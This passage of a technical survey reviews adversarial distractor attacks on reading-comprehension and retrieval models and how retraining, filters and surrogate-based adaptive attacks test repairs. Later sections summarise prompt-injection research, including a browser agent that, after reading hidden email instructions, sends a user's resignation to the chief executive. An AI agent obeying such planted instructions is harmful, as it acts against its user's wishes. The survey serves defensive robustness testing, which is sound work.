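Training on distracting passages helped mostly when none of the passages given at test time contained the answer and the model had to rely on memory. When a passage did contain the answer, as in reading comprehension, the larger model did slightly better after training on ordinary search results than on distracting passages. Half of the distracting training prompts had no relevant passage but still gave the correct answer as the label, which trained the model to answer from memory. A company that wants answers from its own contracts should label such prompts "not in the document".

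Being unable to change the loss may not matter much for a strong model. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of training models to handle poor search results, including two with adversarial losses. The best method beat the worst by 11.1 points of exact match on average for Llama 2 7B, but by 7.8 for the newer Llama 3 8B. On the newer model, training with a randomly chosen search result scored 48.3, compared with 44.3 and 46.9 for the adversarial losses. These were ordinary search results, though, and deliberately chosen distractors might be harder to handle.

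### Changing the prompt or the passages

A customer who can't fine-tune the model can still change its input. The simplest change is to add an instruction to ignore irrelevant text, but this seems to do very little. When Hong and colleagues gave this instruction to three models of about 8 billion parameters, accuracy on questions with distractors changed by at most half a point. One distractor was "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers". Llama 3.1 8B called the parrot a red herring in its reasoning, then used it as a clue and answered "teardrop cells". Larger models may follow the instruction better.

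Worked examples in the prompt can show the model what a distractor looks like. They are in effect a very small training set and could teach the same shortcuts, so the distractors should vary in position and wording, and some examples should have the answer in the last sentence. The examples also make every query longer.

Rewriting the passage worked better. Hong and colleagues had each model rewrite the case without the irrelevant material and then answer from the rewrite. Accuracy rose by 2.8, 8.1 and 15.0 points, with almost no change on questions without distractors, but each answer took three or four seconds instead of a twentieth of a second. Their own method gained 16.7 to 22.8 points. It finds the sentence that most influences the answer and, if that sentence doesn't fit the rest of the case, blocks the model's attention to it. This requires access to the weights but no retraining,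 so it could suit an owner who doesn't want to change the model.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a version of rewriting that works with any model. The model quotes the relevant parts of the text in one call, then answers from the quotations alone in a second. If the question asks for Stannis Baratheon's castle, the model may still quote a sentence about another Baratheon's, and it can't detect the mistake in the second call because it sees only the quotation. Another option is to put the passages inside the model's reasoning text. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that this improved resistance to noisy passages, but a provider may not let customers write to that part of the model's output.

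A filter removes misleading text before the model sees it. This approach was used on images before it was used on documents. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) trained a network to clean altered images for three classifiers without changing their weights, and warned that such training protects only against the kinds of attack it includes. The filter in *Sieve and Sage* is a small classifier that checks all the retrieved passages together. If it finds a misleading one, it rejects the whole set, even if another passage contains the answer. That may be right for medical questions, where no answer is safer than a wrong one. On a help page, though, users still don't get the answer they need, and anyone who can add a misleading passage can stop the system from responding.

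Customers can often retrain the retriever, the model that selects passages, even when the question-answering model is closed. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) tested a retriever with 0.6 billion parameters and found that distractors affected it whatever instruction it received. The paper then fine-tuned the retriever on SQuAD, using texts that resembled the question but didn't answer it as examples of what not to retrieve. A better retriever still can't remove a distractor that is in the same passage as the answer.

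Customers can also report failures to the provider, with the original and altered passages, the correct answer, the model version and the number of runs. The provider decides whether and when to act. It helps to hold back some of the failures for testing any fix, since a provider could fix the reported examples without fixing the weakness behind them.

### Replacing the deployed model with a defended surrogate

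If the deployed model can't change, the customer could make the surrogate robust and use it instead. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers with a method called DUCD. The method trains a surrogate on the target's outputs, then applies randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly noised copies of an image and returns the most common answer. For images that pass a statistical test, no change below a certain size can alter that answer.

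The surrogates were nearly as accurate as their targets (93.0% and 93.2% in one case), although accuracy fell to 89.1% when the query images came from a slightly different source. Two kinds of attack that succeeded up to 90% of the time on undefended models succeeded less than 20% of the time on defended ones. The defense mostly failed against a third kind, which can change every pixel slightly.

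DUCD would be hard to use for reading comprehension. Its surrogate learned from the target's raw scores for each class, which black-box access doesn't provide. Li and colleagues used up to 20 million queries, which would cost about $26,000 at the rate Krishna and colleagues used in their estimate. Smoothing took 4,000 noisy copies of each image in their main tests, which is far too many runs for a language model. Noise that deletes or replaces words could also remove the answer. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only small changes to the input, and a distractor adds a whole sentence.

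A customer willing to replace the model could retrain an open-weight model on ordinary questions and distractors with correct answers, rather than copy the old model and inherit its mistakes.

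## Testing the repair against altered versions of the same attack

A retrained model can do well on an attack because it reads more carefully or because it has learned to spot that attack. Testing on more examples of the same attack can't distinguish the two, so a tester has to change details that wouldn't affect a careful reader, such as the distractor's position or the false name in it, and see whether the improvement lasts.

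### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang ran this kind of test on BiDAF. They used only AddSent's automatic steps, because having people correct a distractor for every SQuAD training question would have cost too much. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original examples plus an attacked copy of each, so up to half of the training data was adversarial. As a control, they trained a second BiDAF on the original data alone.

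They then tested both models on a variant called AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person's name. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test | Original training data | With AddSent examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.8 | 75.1 | – |
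| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | 87% |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | 12% |

The recovered share is (70.4 − 34.8) / (75.8 − 34.8), or about 87%, for AddSent and (39.2 − 34.3) / (75.8 − 34.3), or about 12%, for AddSentMod. The two attacks did almost equal damage to the control, so the retrained model failed on AddSentMod because of something in the retraining, not simply because AddSentMod is a harder attack.

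Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both behaviors improve accuracy on the training data. For example, "Jeff Dean" probably appeared in thousands of training passages and was almost never the correct answer.

The model had trained on uncorrected distractors, yet it recovered 87% on a test whose distractors people had edited. The shortcut evidently still works when the distractors are lightly reworded, so a tester who only reworded the attack would have concluded that the repair worked.

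### Separating position from fake answers

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so this experiment can't show which change did more harm. Wang and Bansal repeated the experiment with a stronger model, which ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. They also added two tests that change only the distractor's position. AddSentPrepend puts it first, and AddSentRandom puts it at a random position.

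They also compared training on AddSent with training on AddSentDiverse, a more varied version. AddSentDiverse inserts each distractor at a random position and picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from the correct answers to other SQuAD training questions. AddSent uses "Chicago" as the fake answer whenever the real answer is a place, while AddSentDiverse might use any place in the training answers.

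| Test | Original data, F1 | AddSent training, F1 | Varied training, F1 | Recovered, AddSent training | Recovered, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 | – | – |
| AddSent | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 | 88% | 82% |
| AddSentPrepend | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 | 24% | 83% |
| AddSentRandom | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 | 42% | 80% |
| AddSentMod | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 | 11% | 82% |

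AddSent training recovered 11% on AddSentMod, almost the same as in Jia and Liang's experiment, even though the model was different and the share of adversarial data was much smaller (20%). The shortcut is therefore not specific to BiDAF or caused by using too many adversarial examples.

The change in the distractor's position accounts for most of the repair's failure. Moving the distractor from the end of the passage to the start cut the recovered share from 88% to 24%, and also changing the fake answers cut it to 11%. Neither paper tested new fake answers with the distractor still at the end, where the model could have rejected it by its position.

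The AddSentRandom score fits the same explanation. In a passage of five sentences, a randomly placed distractor comes last one time in six. If the model scored 79.55 in those cases and 51.96 in all others, its average would be about 56.6, near the actual 59.03. Wang and Bansal also found that in 77% of the remaining errors, the model took its answer from the distractor.

### Where to put distractors in the training data

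Wang and Bansal trained six more models that differed in where the training distractors stood. The table gives F1.

| Position in training | Distractor last (AddSent) | Distractor first (AddSentPrepend) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |
| Always third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Always sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |

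(Wang and Bansal describe the first four training sets as versions of AddSentDiverse. But the scores for last and random placement almost exactly match those of models trained with AddSent's fixed fake answers, so these models probably used the fixed answers too.)

Training with distractors at one end protects that end and leaves the other exposed. Wang and Bansal explain this with a simple formula. Let X be the distractor's position in a training passage, counted from the start, and Y the number of sentences after it. A model that reads in both directions can learn both. In a new passage of n sentences, the position of sentence a then marks it as a likely distractor with a strength of

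P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a).

Suppose half the training passages have three sentences and half have six, including the distractor. If the distractor always comes last, the last sentence of a six-sentence passage scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the third scores 0.5, and the rest score 0. If the distractor is equally likely to be anywhere, all six sentences score 1/3, so the model can't use position to pick out the distractor.

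The formula correctly predicted the results for the third and sixth sentences. Always using the sixth should protect the end much better than the start, because the sixth sentence of a SQuAD passage is often at or near the end. Always using the third should protect the end only slightly better than the start.

Random placement can damage the passage, though, because a new sentence in the middle can separate a pronoun from the person it refers to. Jia and Liang avoided the middle for this reason. Their Super Bowl passage begins with a sentence about Peyton Manning, followed by "He is also the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl". If the Jeff Dean sentence came between them, "he" would seem to refer to Jeff Dean. Wang and Bansal don't describe a check for this. A tester who inserts distractors in the middle should have people read a sample, or choose places where the next sentence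 doesn't begin with a pronoun.

Chen and Tanrikulu tested for the position shortcut more crudely, by shuffling the whole passage. When they fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples, the score on shuffled passages leveled off and then fell as the fine-tuning set grew, as one would expect if the model relied increasingly on position. But shuffling makes any passage harder to follow, and they give no score for shuffled passages without distractors, so position may explain less of the lost gain than it seems to.

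### Fake answers and word features

Familiarity with the fake answers mattered less than the position of the distractor, which made a difference of about 28 points. Wang and Bansal compared two models trained with randomly placed distractors. The model trained on AddSent's fixed fake answers scored 77.37 when the test used the same answers and 73.65 when it used new ones, a drop of nearly 4 points. The model trained on varied fake answers scored 77.45 and 77.06. Each model was trained only once, so the 4-point drop could partly be chance.

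After varied training, the model still scored about 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions. Wang and Bansal suspected that it had trouble recognizing opposites, because words such as "domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar contexts and so have similar numerical representations. They gave the model two extra inputs for every word in the question and the passage, one indicating whether the other text contained a synonym of that word and one indicating whether it contained an antonym.

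| Model and training | Ordinary questions, F1 | AddSent, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| Original data, with word features | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Varied training | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| Varied training, with word features | 84.49 | 78.91 |

Without adversarial examples in training, the features added only about 2 points on AddSent. Wang and Bansal argue that a model rarely gets an ordinary SQuAD question wrong by missing an antonym, so it doesn't learn to use the information. When training included varied adversarial examples, the features added another 2 points and almost eliminated the drop in performance on ordinary questions.

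The test favors these features because they come from WordNet, the database AddSent uses to choose antonyms, so they flag the words that the attack swapped. A fairer test would use opposites that WordNet doesn't list. The features also don't help with changed names, which caused most of the 46 remaining errors in which the model still chose an answer from the distractor.

### How far the varied training reaches

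The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored 82% on AddSentMod, which shows that the repair holds within the family of attacks that Wang and Bansal chose. AddSentMod changes only the distractor's position and its fake answer, both of which AddSentDiverse had randomized. A distractor at the start with an unfamiliar name is therefore one more combination of the kind the model had trained on, so the result can't show that varied training made the model robust to attacks outside that family.

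Everything else about the distractors stayed the same. Each passage had exactly one distractor, built from the question by the same rules, with a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. A model could pass all four tests by rejecting any sentence that repeats the question with a word or two changed.

That rule is close to what a careful reader does, so it is hard to say whether it counts as a shortcut. If the model had rejected every sentence that resembles the question, its ordinary score would have fallen by far more than 1.2 points, because most SQuAD answers are in such sentences, as Wang and Bansal point out. The model must therefore be distinguishing altered copies from faithful ones, but these tests can't show whether it does so by comparing their meaning with the question's or by recognizing the style of rule-made sentences.

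A model could also exploit the number of distractors, for example by rejecting one suspicious sentence and accepting the rest. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) puts several distractors in one passage, partly because the extra variety leaves fewer biases for a model to learn. It also describes a distractor containing words from the correct answer, which worked best immediately before the sentence with the real answer. Distance from the answer may therefore matter too, but none of Wang and Bansal's tests isolates it.

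A recovered share above 100% can be a sign that the model has learned a shortcut. *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) retrained models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The attack lowered one model's score from 42.5 to 29.9. Adding adversarial examples to the ordinary training data raised the score under attack to 41.9, a recovered share of 95%. Training on adversarial examples alone raised it to 49.0, a share of 152%, but lowered the score on ordinary questions to 41.0. Distractors shouldn't make questions easier, so a model that does better with them than without them has probably learned to use a clue in the way the attack alters the passage.

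### The same shortcut in large language models

Large language models learn position shortcuts too, as shown by research on defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in a document so that the model will obey it. The hidden text is an instruction rather than a false answer like a distractor, but the training is similar. The model is trained on passages with added text and learns to respond as if that text weren't there.

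Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The hidden instruction always came at the end of the document when they trained the first version, but came at the start about half the time when they trained the second. The first version completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks that required software tools, the second 84.5%, and the original model 59.8%. When a user asked the first version to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply because it had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own.

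Testing the attack alone would have made the worse model look better. Hidden instructions succeeded 0% of the time on that model, which was trained with a fixed position, and 1.9% on the other.

The position of the inserted text also matters when training separate detectors. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models to detect instructions hidden in SQuAD passages. Detectors trained only on instructions at the start, or only on instructions at the end, did much worse when the instructions were elsewhere. Training on instructions in the middle generalized better, as it did for Wang and Bansal, but Chen, Li and colleagues still recommend training on all three positions.

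### Word sequences found on a surrogate

None of these experiments retrained a model on distractors found by searching a surrogate, so it is only possible to infer what would happen.

The word sequences that Nizar and Kobren found look even easier to recognize than AddSent's sentences. Eight of the ten words in the sequence used against the question about Warsaw's theaters come from that question, and the other two, "land main", are the wrong answer the model gave. A model could learn to ignore any ungrammatical string full of question words without getting better at distinguishing Jeff Dean from John Elway.

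Krishna and colleagues' classifier for scrambled questions showed that models can detect text like this. A model retrained on word sequences would therefore probably have a high recovered share on new sequences from the same search, but that would be little evidence that it reads better.

If an owner's main worry is that someone will paste nonsense into a document to disrupt the system, a model that has learned to skip gibberish may be enough. But the model might also miss answers in headings, tables and parts lists, which aren't sentences either. It would also remain vulnerable to fluent distractors, which are far more common in ordinary text.

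A search that always uses the same surrogate may keep choosing the same few words because they happen to mislead that model. The repaired model could then learn to reject those specific words, just as BiDAF learned to reject "Jeff Dean". Using several surrogates would make this less likely. Distractors from a surrogate that wasn't used to create the training data would test for it.

### A test for each feature

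A tester can look for all these shortcuts in the same way. The first step is to list what the training distractors have in common. The next is to make a new version of the test for each feature, changing only that feature and keeping the same questions. These are some changes to try:

| Feature | Sentence distractors | Word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First, middle, last, next to the answer | The same |
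| Content | New fake answers of the same type | Words outside the list used in the search |
| Amount | Two or three distractors | Five or twenty words instead of ten |
| Form | A different sentence pattern | The same words worked into a grammatical sentence |
| Source | Sentences by a language model instead of fixed rules | A surrogate not used for the training data |

The position test should cover more than the two ends of the passage, because the most damaging position varies by model. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, two models did worst with the distractor at the start, and a third did worst with it at a random position. Some changes can also make a distractor invalid. For example, rewriting a meaningless word sequence as a sentence may produce a statement that contradicts the passage, so people need to check the new versions.

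Keeping the same questions matters because differences between two sets of questions can be mistaken for the effect of the alteration. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether words common in attacks, such as "override", make security filters reject harmless requests. One filter, LakeraGuard, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless requests and 58.5% of a different set of harmless requests that contained such words. When the researchers removed the words from the second set, the filter still rejected 47.7%. The words therefore accounted for only about 11 of the 49 points between the two sets, and the rest must have come from other differences between them.

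For each suspicious word, the same paper's test design includes a control that inserts a neutral word of similar length into the same kind of request. The equivalent in reading comprehension is an added sentence unrelated to the question. If the repaired model also fails on that, the problem is the extra text, and the distractor's wording may not matter.

The tester scores the original and the repaired model on each version and calculates the recovered share. The original model's score is essential because changing an attack can weaken it, especially if the attack is a word sequence, where the search chose each word to fit the others. If a shuffled sequence lowers the original model's F1 only from 90 to 88, a one-point gain counts as a 50% recovery. It makes sense to calculate a share only where the attack lowers the original model's F1 by at least 10 points or so, and to report the F1 scores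 next to it. Even with 1,000 questions and a 40-point loss, differences of a few percentage points between shares could easily be due to chance.

Changing one feature at a time can miss shortcuts when either one alone is enough to reject the distractor. Suppose a model rejects any sentence that comes last or mentions Jeff Dean. It will reject a distractor about Jeff Dean at the start and one about Charles Babbage at the end, so it passes both tests. It fails only when both features change together. The set should therefore include one version that changes every feature at once.

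A more direct check gives the suspicious feature to the correct answer. Without adding a distractor, the tester can move the sentence with the answer to the end of the passage, or write a passage in which Jeff Dean really is the quarterback. A model that has learned either shortcut will start to get these easy questions wrong.

The advice to leave one type of attack out of the training data also applies to single features. Varying position and fake answers in training is worthwhile, given how much it helped Wang and Bansal's model. But an owner who varies every feature in the table has nothing new left to test with, so it makes sense to save one row for testing, such as distractors written by a language model.

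## Attacking the repaired model again

Every test in the previous section uses an attack that the tester planned. An attacker has no reason to keep to those attacks and will look for whatever misleads the model now. To find out whether new attacks would mislead the repaired model, a tester has to attack it again.

Replaying the old failures means sending the repaired model the passages that made it fail before. This takes one query per passage and shows whether the model still makes the same mistakes. Trying the attack type that the owner left out of training shows whether the repair extends beyond the distractors in the training set. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows how the owner repaired the model runs a new search for failures.

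A repaired model can easily score well when the old attacks are replayed. If it trained on those passages, it may have memorized them. Even passages held back from training are a selected group, because each was included for being one the original model got wrong, and any retraining changes some of those answers. Krishna and colleagues found that even a different random seed changes many answers to nonsense inputs, so a model retrained only on ordinary data would probably get some of the old word sequences right by chance.

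The control model from the retraining step shows how many of the replayed failures retraining fixes without the adversarial examples. If the control model passes 40% of them and the repaired model passes 90%, the adversarial examples account for only 50 of those 90 percentage points. Replay is most useful later, for checking that an update hasn't brought an old failure back.

### Why an old surrogate goes stale

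A surrogate copies the deployed model as it was when the tester collected its answers. Retraining changes the deployed model's answers, especially on passages with distractors, while the surrogate stays the same. A new search on the old surrogate will therefore mostly find distractors that exploit the weaknesses the repair targeted. Many of these will fail on the repaired model even if it has other weaknesses.

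Suppose distractors from the old surrogate broke the deployed model on 500 of 1,000 questions before the repair and on 50 after it. The failure rate on those distractors fell by 90%. If a search on an up-to-date surrogate then breaks the repaired model on 400 of the questions, the overall failure rate has fallen by only 20%, and most of the remaining failures come from distractors that the old surrogate would not have suggested. Similarly, Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF resisted AddSent but failed on AddSentMod.

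Awad and colleagues' results on image classifiers also support this. Adversarially trained targets resisted attacks made on ordinary surrogates much better than attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) provides closer evidence from a deployed language model. It describes Google DeepMind's tests of prompt injection (planted instructions). The success rate of attacks saved from Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist them. But one new adaptive attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, so replaying only the saved attacks would have badly underestimated how often a newly searched-for attack could succeed. Gemini 2.5 was also a newer model, so the training may not explain the whole fall in the saved attacks' success rate.

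A repair may still have helped even if an adaptive attack succeeds. If a search needs 50 queries per failure on the original model and 5,000 on the repaired one, the repair has made attacks much harder, even if a patient attacker can still break both models. The tester should give the search the same budget against each model and report the number of queries as well as the failure rate.

### Extracting a new surrogate

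Nizar and Kobren never reached this stage, so the following procedure extends theirs and is untested.

1. Fix the version. The owner stops changing the repaired model during the test, and the tester chooses passages that appeared in neither the training data nor an earlier search.
2. Collect new answers. The tester sends the old extraction queries to the repaired model, adds some passages with distractors, and records what it answers now.
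3. Train a new surrogate on those answers. It is safer to start from a pretrained model than from the old surrogate, which may keep some of its old mistakes.
4. Check that the new surrogate shares the repaired model's errors.
5. Repeat the search with the same settings as before.
6. Send the resulting passages to the repaired model and, if it is still available, to the original one. The earlier checks on validity and repeated runs apply here too.

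Collecting the answers again could take as many queries as the first extraction. A tester can first resend about 1,000 of the old queries and count how many answers changed. If the repair changed few answers on ordinary passages and many on passages with distractors, most of the new queries should use passages with distractors.

Checking the surrogate is harder than the first time, because a repaired model makes fewer mistakes to compare. Suppose it answers 460 of 500 passages with distractors correctly, and the surrogate gets the same 460 right. The two agree on 92% of the passages even if their answers differ on all of the other 40. The tester should measure agreement on those 40 alone, because they show whether the surrogate makes the same mistakes, and may need a larger test set to have enough of them.

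Testing the new distractors on the original model helps explain where the failures came from. If a distractor causes only the repaired model to fail, retraining may have created the weakness, perhaps by teaching a shortcut. If it causes both models to fail, the first search probably missed it, and the training set needs more variety.

If the new search finds very few failures, the repaired model may be robust, or the surrogate may be a poor copy that misses failures the model still has. The owner can check by running the search directly on the deployed model. In Nizar and Kobren's experiment, a direct search did far more damage than any surrogate attack.

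### Training on small perturbations

Some researchers hoped to avoid this cycle by training on a more general kind of attack. Their method leaves the words alone and slightly shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. If x stands for the embeddings of a passage and question, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to them, the shift in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* is

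r = 0.01 · ‖x‖ · g / ‖g‖.

This moves the embeddings by 1% of their overall size in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The model then trains on both the original and the shifted embeddings. That 2019 paper and *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) both tested the trained model on AddSent. The table gives F1 scores.

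| Model and training | Ordinary questions | AddSent | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 91.4 | 61.0 | – |
| BERT-large, perturbations (2019) | 92.4 | 63.5 | 8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.5 | 59.7 | – |
| RoBERTa-base, standard perturbations (2021) | 92.1 | 63.2 | 11% |
| RoBERTa-base, PQAT (2021) | 92.3 | 64.7 | 16% |

PQAT, Yang and colleagues' own method, applies one shift to every occurrence of a word in the passage and another to every occurrence of that word in the question.

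The 2019 paper concludes that perturbation training can't defend against such distractors, while Yang and colleagues write that the standard method improved robustness by about 5%. But in their own results, the standard method gained only 3.5 points on AddSent and 3.8 on AddOneSent, and the 5-point gain came from PQAT.

That leaves a one-point difference between the standard method's gains in 2019 and 2021. The baselines don't explain it, since the two models started within 1.3 points of each other on AddSent. The choice of model might explain it, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The 2021 experiments calculated each shift in two steps instead of one and averaged four runs, and the 2019 model also trained on extra questions without answers. With only about 1,000 AddSent questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

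In both papers, a model trained with standard perturbations still scored 28.9 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions. The 2019 paper's gain looks like a side effect of generally better reading, because the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by about 12% on ordinary questions but only 6% on AddSent. In the 2021 paper, it shrank by 7% on ordinary questions and 9% on AddSent. By comparison, Wang and Bansal's varied distractors recovered 82% of the loss on AddSent.

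### Generating distractors from the model itself

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) also used gradients in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, but turned the results into words that the model could train on.

1. The program inserts ten blank positions between two sentences of a passage. Each position holds a weighted mixture of up to 200 candidate words.
2. It adjusts the weights until the model favors an answer inside the inserted text and gives the correct answer a low probability.
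3. It keeps the word with the largest weight at each position.
4. It adds the altered passages to the training data with their correct answers, retrains the model, and attacks the retrained model in the same way.

There were up to five rounds, each using 5% of the training questions. To add variety, the program randomly made some of the inserted text similar to the question and some dissimilar. One passage was about phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed was released by burning. The correct answer to its question was "Air", but inserting the text "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best" made QANet answer "burnt".

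Liu and colleagues say they treat the model as a black box, meaning only that they don't alter its design. Their method needs gradients, so a tester with only black-box access would have to run it on a surrogate.

They tested the repaired models on AddSent, AddAny and three sets of their own. The first widens AddAny's vocabulary, the second repeats the sentence containing the answer with the answer removed, and the third turns that sentence into a denial of a false answer, as when "I like this book" becomes "I do not like this movie". The table gives BERT-base's F1 after training on the generated text, on AddSentDiverse, or on both.

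| Test | Original | AddSentDiverse | Generated text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 81.7 |
| AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| AddAny, wider vocabulary | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| Answer removed | 74.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| False answer denied | 69.9 | 73.5 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

Training on generated gibberish recovered 88% of the performance lost to AddAny's gibberish, but only 19% of that lost to AddSent's sentences. On BERT-large, it raised the AddSent score by 2.9 points, little more than the 2.5-point gain from the 2019 embedding shifts.

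Liu and colleagues argue that their method is more general. On their three new test sets, four models repaired with it gained an average of 4.7 points, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse. But most of that gain came from the wider version of AddAny, whose distractors resemble the generated training text. The models gained an average of 11.2 points there, compared with 0.9 on the set with the answer removed and 2.0 on the set with a false answer denied. QANet did slightly worse on the last two sets after the repair.

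Training on the grammatical sentences in AddSentDiverse recovered 91% of BERT-base's loss on AddAny, an attack that the training data left out. Both kinds of distractor reuse words from the question, and the model may have learned to handle this overlap. QANet gained nothing on AddAny from the same training, so the benefit may depend on language-model pretraining. An attack left out of training is a weaker test than it seems if it shares an obvious feature with the attacks included.

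None of these scores comes from an adaptive attack. The AddAny set consists of stored word sequences that Jia and Liang found on older models. The unrepaired BERT-base already scored 47.8 on them, whereas Nizar and Kobren's BERT-base scored 5.9 when AddAny was run directly against it. A score of about 85 after retraining therefore shows resistance to old sequences, but a new search might still find many that work.

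The training process comes closest to a fresh attack, because every round searches for inputs that mislead the latest model. Liu and colleagues found that this search became less successful over successive rounds, and that scores on the adversarial sets leveled off after four or five. The model may have become harder to mislead, or training may have made its gradients less useful to the search, as happened with Tramèr and colleagues' image classifiers. An attack that doesn't use the model's own gradients could help distinguish these explanations.

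### Planted instructions and wrong answers

The largest programs of repeated attack and retraining now focus on planted instructions, which make the model do something other than what the user asked, whereas distractors make it answer the user's question wrongly. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds an email with hidden instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

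A model can learn to ignore commands in documents and still confuse Jeff Dean with John Elway, because the distractor sentence about Jeff Dean contains no command. The developers' results therefore provide evidence about the value of repeated attacks, but little about how well their models resist distractors.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent, and retrains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025 it reported that it had released one such retrained model to all Atlas users. The automated attacker has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so it may find failures that an outsider with a surrogate would miss. OpenAI doesn't give success rates before and after the update, and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

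Google's process for its Workspace products puts more weight on cataloging attacks. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company reproduces each newly discovered attack, checks it for duplicates and generates variants. It divides the variants into training and validation sets, then runs simulated attacks with and without the new defense. This comparison isolates the effect of the defense, but the validation examples are variants of known attacks. New kinds of attack have to come from Google's own attack teams, public reports, or the outside researchers it pays for finding them.

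Fixed tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, leaving little room for scores to improve. OpenAI responded by training a stronger automated attacker through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other.

Some recent models have had much better results against repeated attacks than Gemini 2.5. Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment had a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on a later model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from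 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

The true success rate could still be above zero despite no successes in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, a true rate of 2.3% would produce none about 5% of the time. The attackers, tasks and surrounding safeguards also differ from those in Google's test, so the gap between these figures and 94.6% doesn't measure how much the training improved.

### When more failures make a worse repair

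Repeating the search produces more training examples, but they may be near copies of one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two published attack tools on the same small language model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tested the copies with three attacks that neither had trained on.

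The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with the most effective new attack succeeding on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose ones they already knew to be vulnerable, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. They attribute the pattern at least partly to the tools reusing a few tricks in different words.

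A word search on a single surrogate could easily have the same problem. A tester should group confirmed failures by what seems to cause them and limit how many from each group go into the training data. A thousand failures of one type may be less useful for training than fifty from each of six types.

The same researchers built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. After retraining with this system, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who kept adapting for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. Part of that difference comes from the harder tasks. Zorz reports that retraining didn't make the original small model more cautious, as it completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%.

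### Defenses that change the text

Repairs that don't retrain the model also need an adaptive test. Zhou and colleagues tried several defenses of this kind against their misleading document edits, which contain neither false claims nor instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that sent GPT-5.1's next search to the wrong subject, and its accuracy on unedited documents, both in percent.

| Defense | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
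|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Detector for planted instructions | 82.6 | 100.0 |
| Check that claims have support | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Vote among several answers | 75.7 | 98.6 |
| Paraphrase the documents | 50.7 | 88.9 |
| Summarize the documents | 39.6 | 77.8 |
| Salience Normalization | 15.3 | 94.4 |
| Salience Normalization, adaptive attack | 23.6 | 94.4 |

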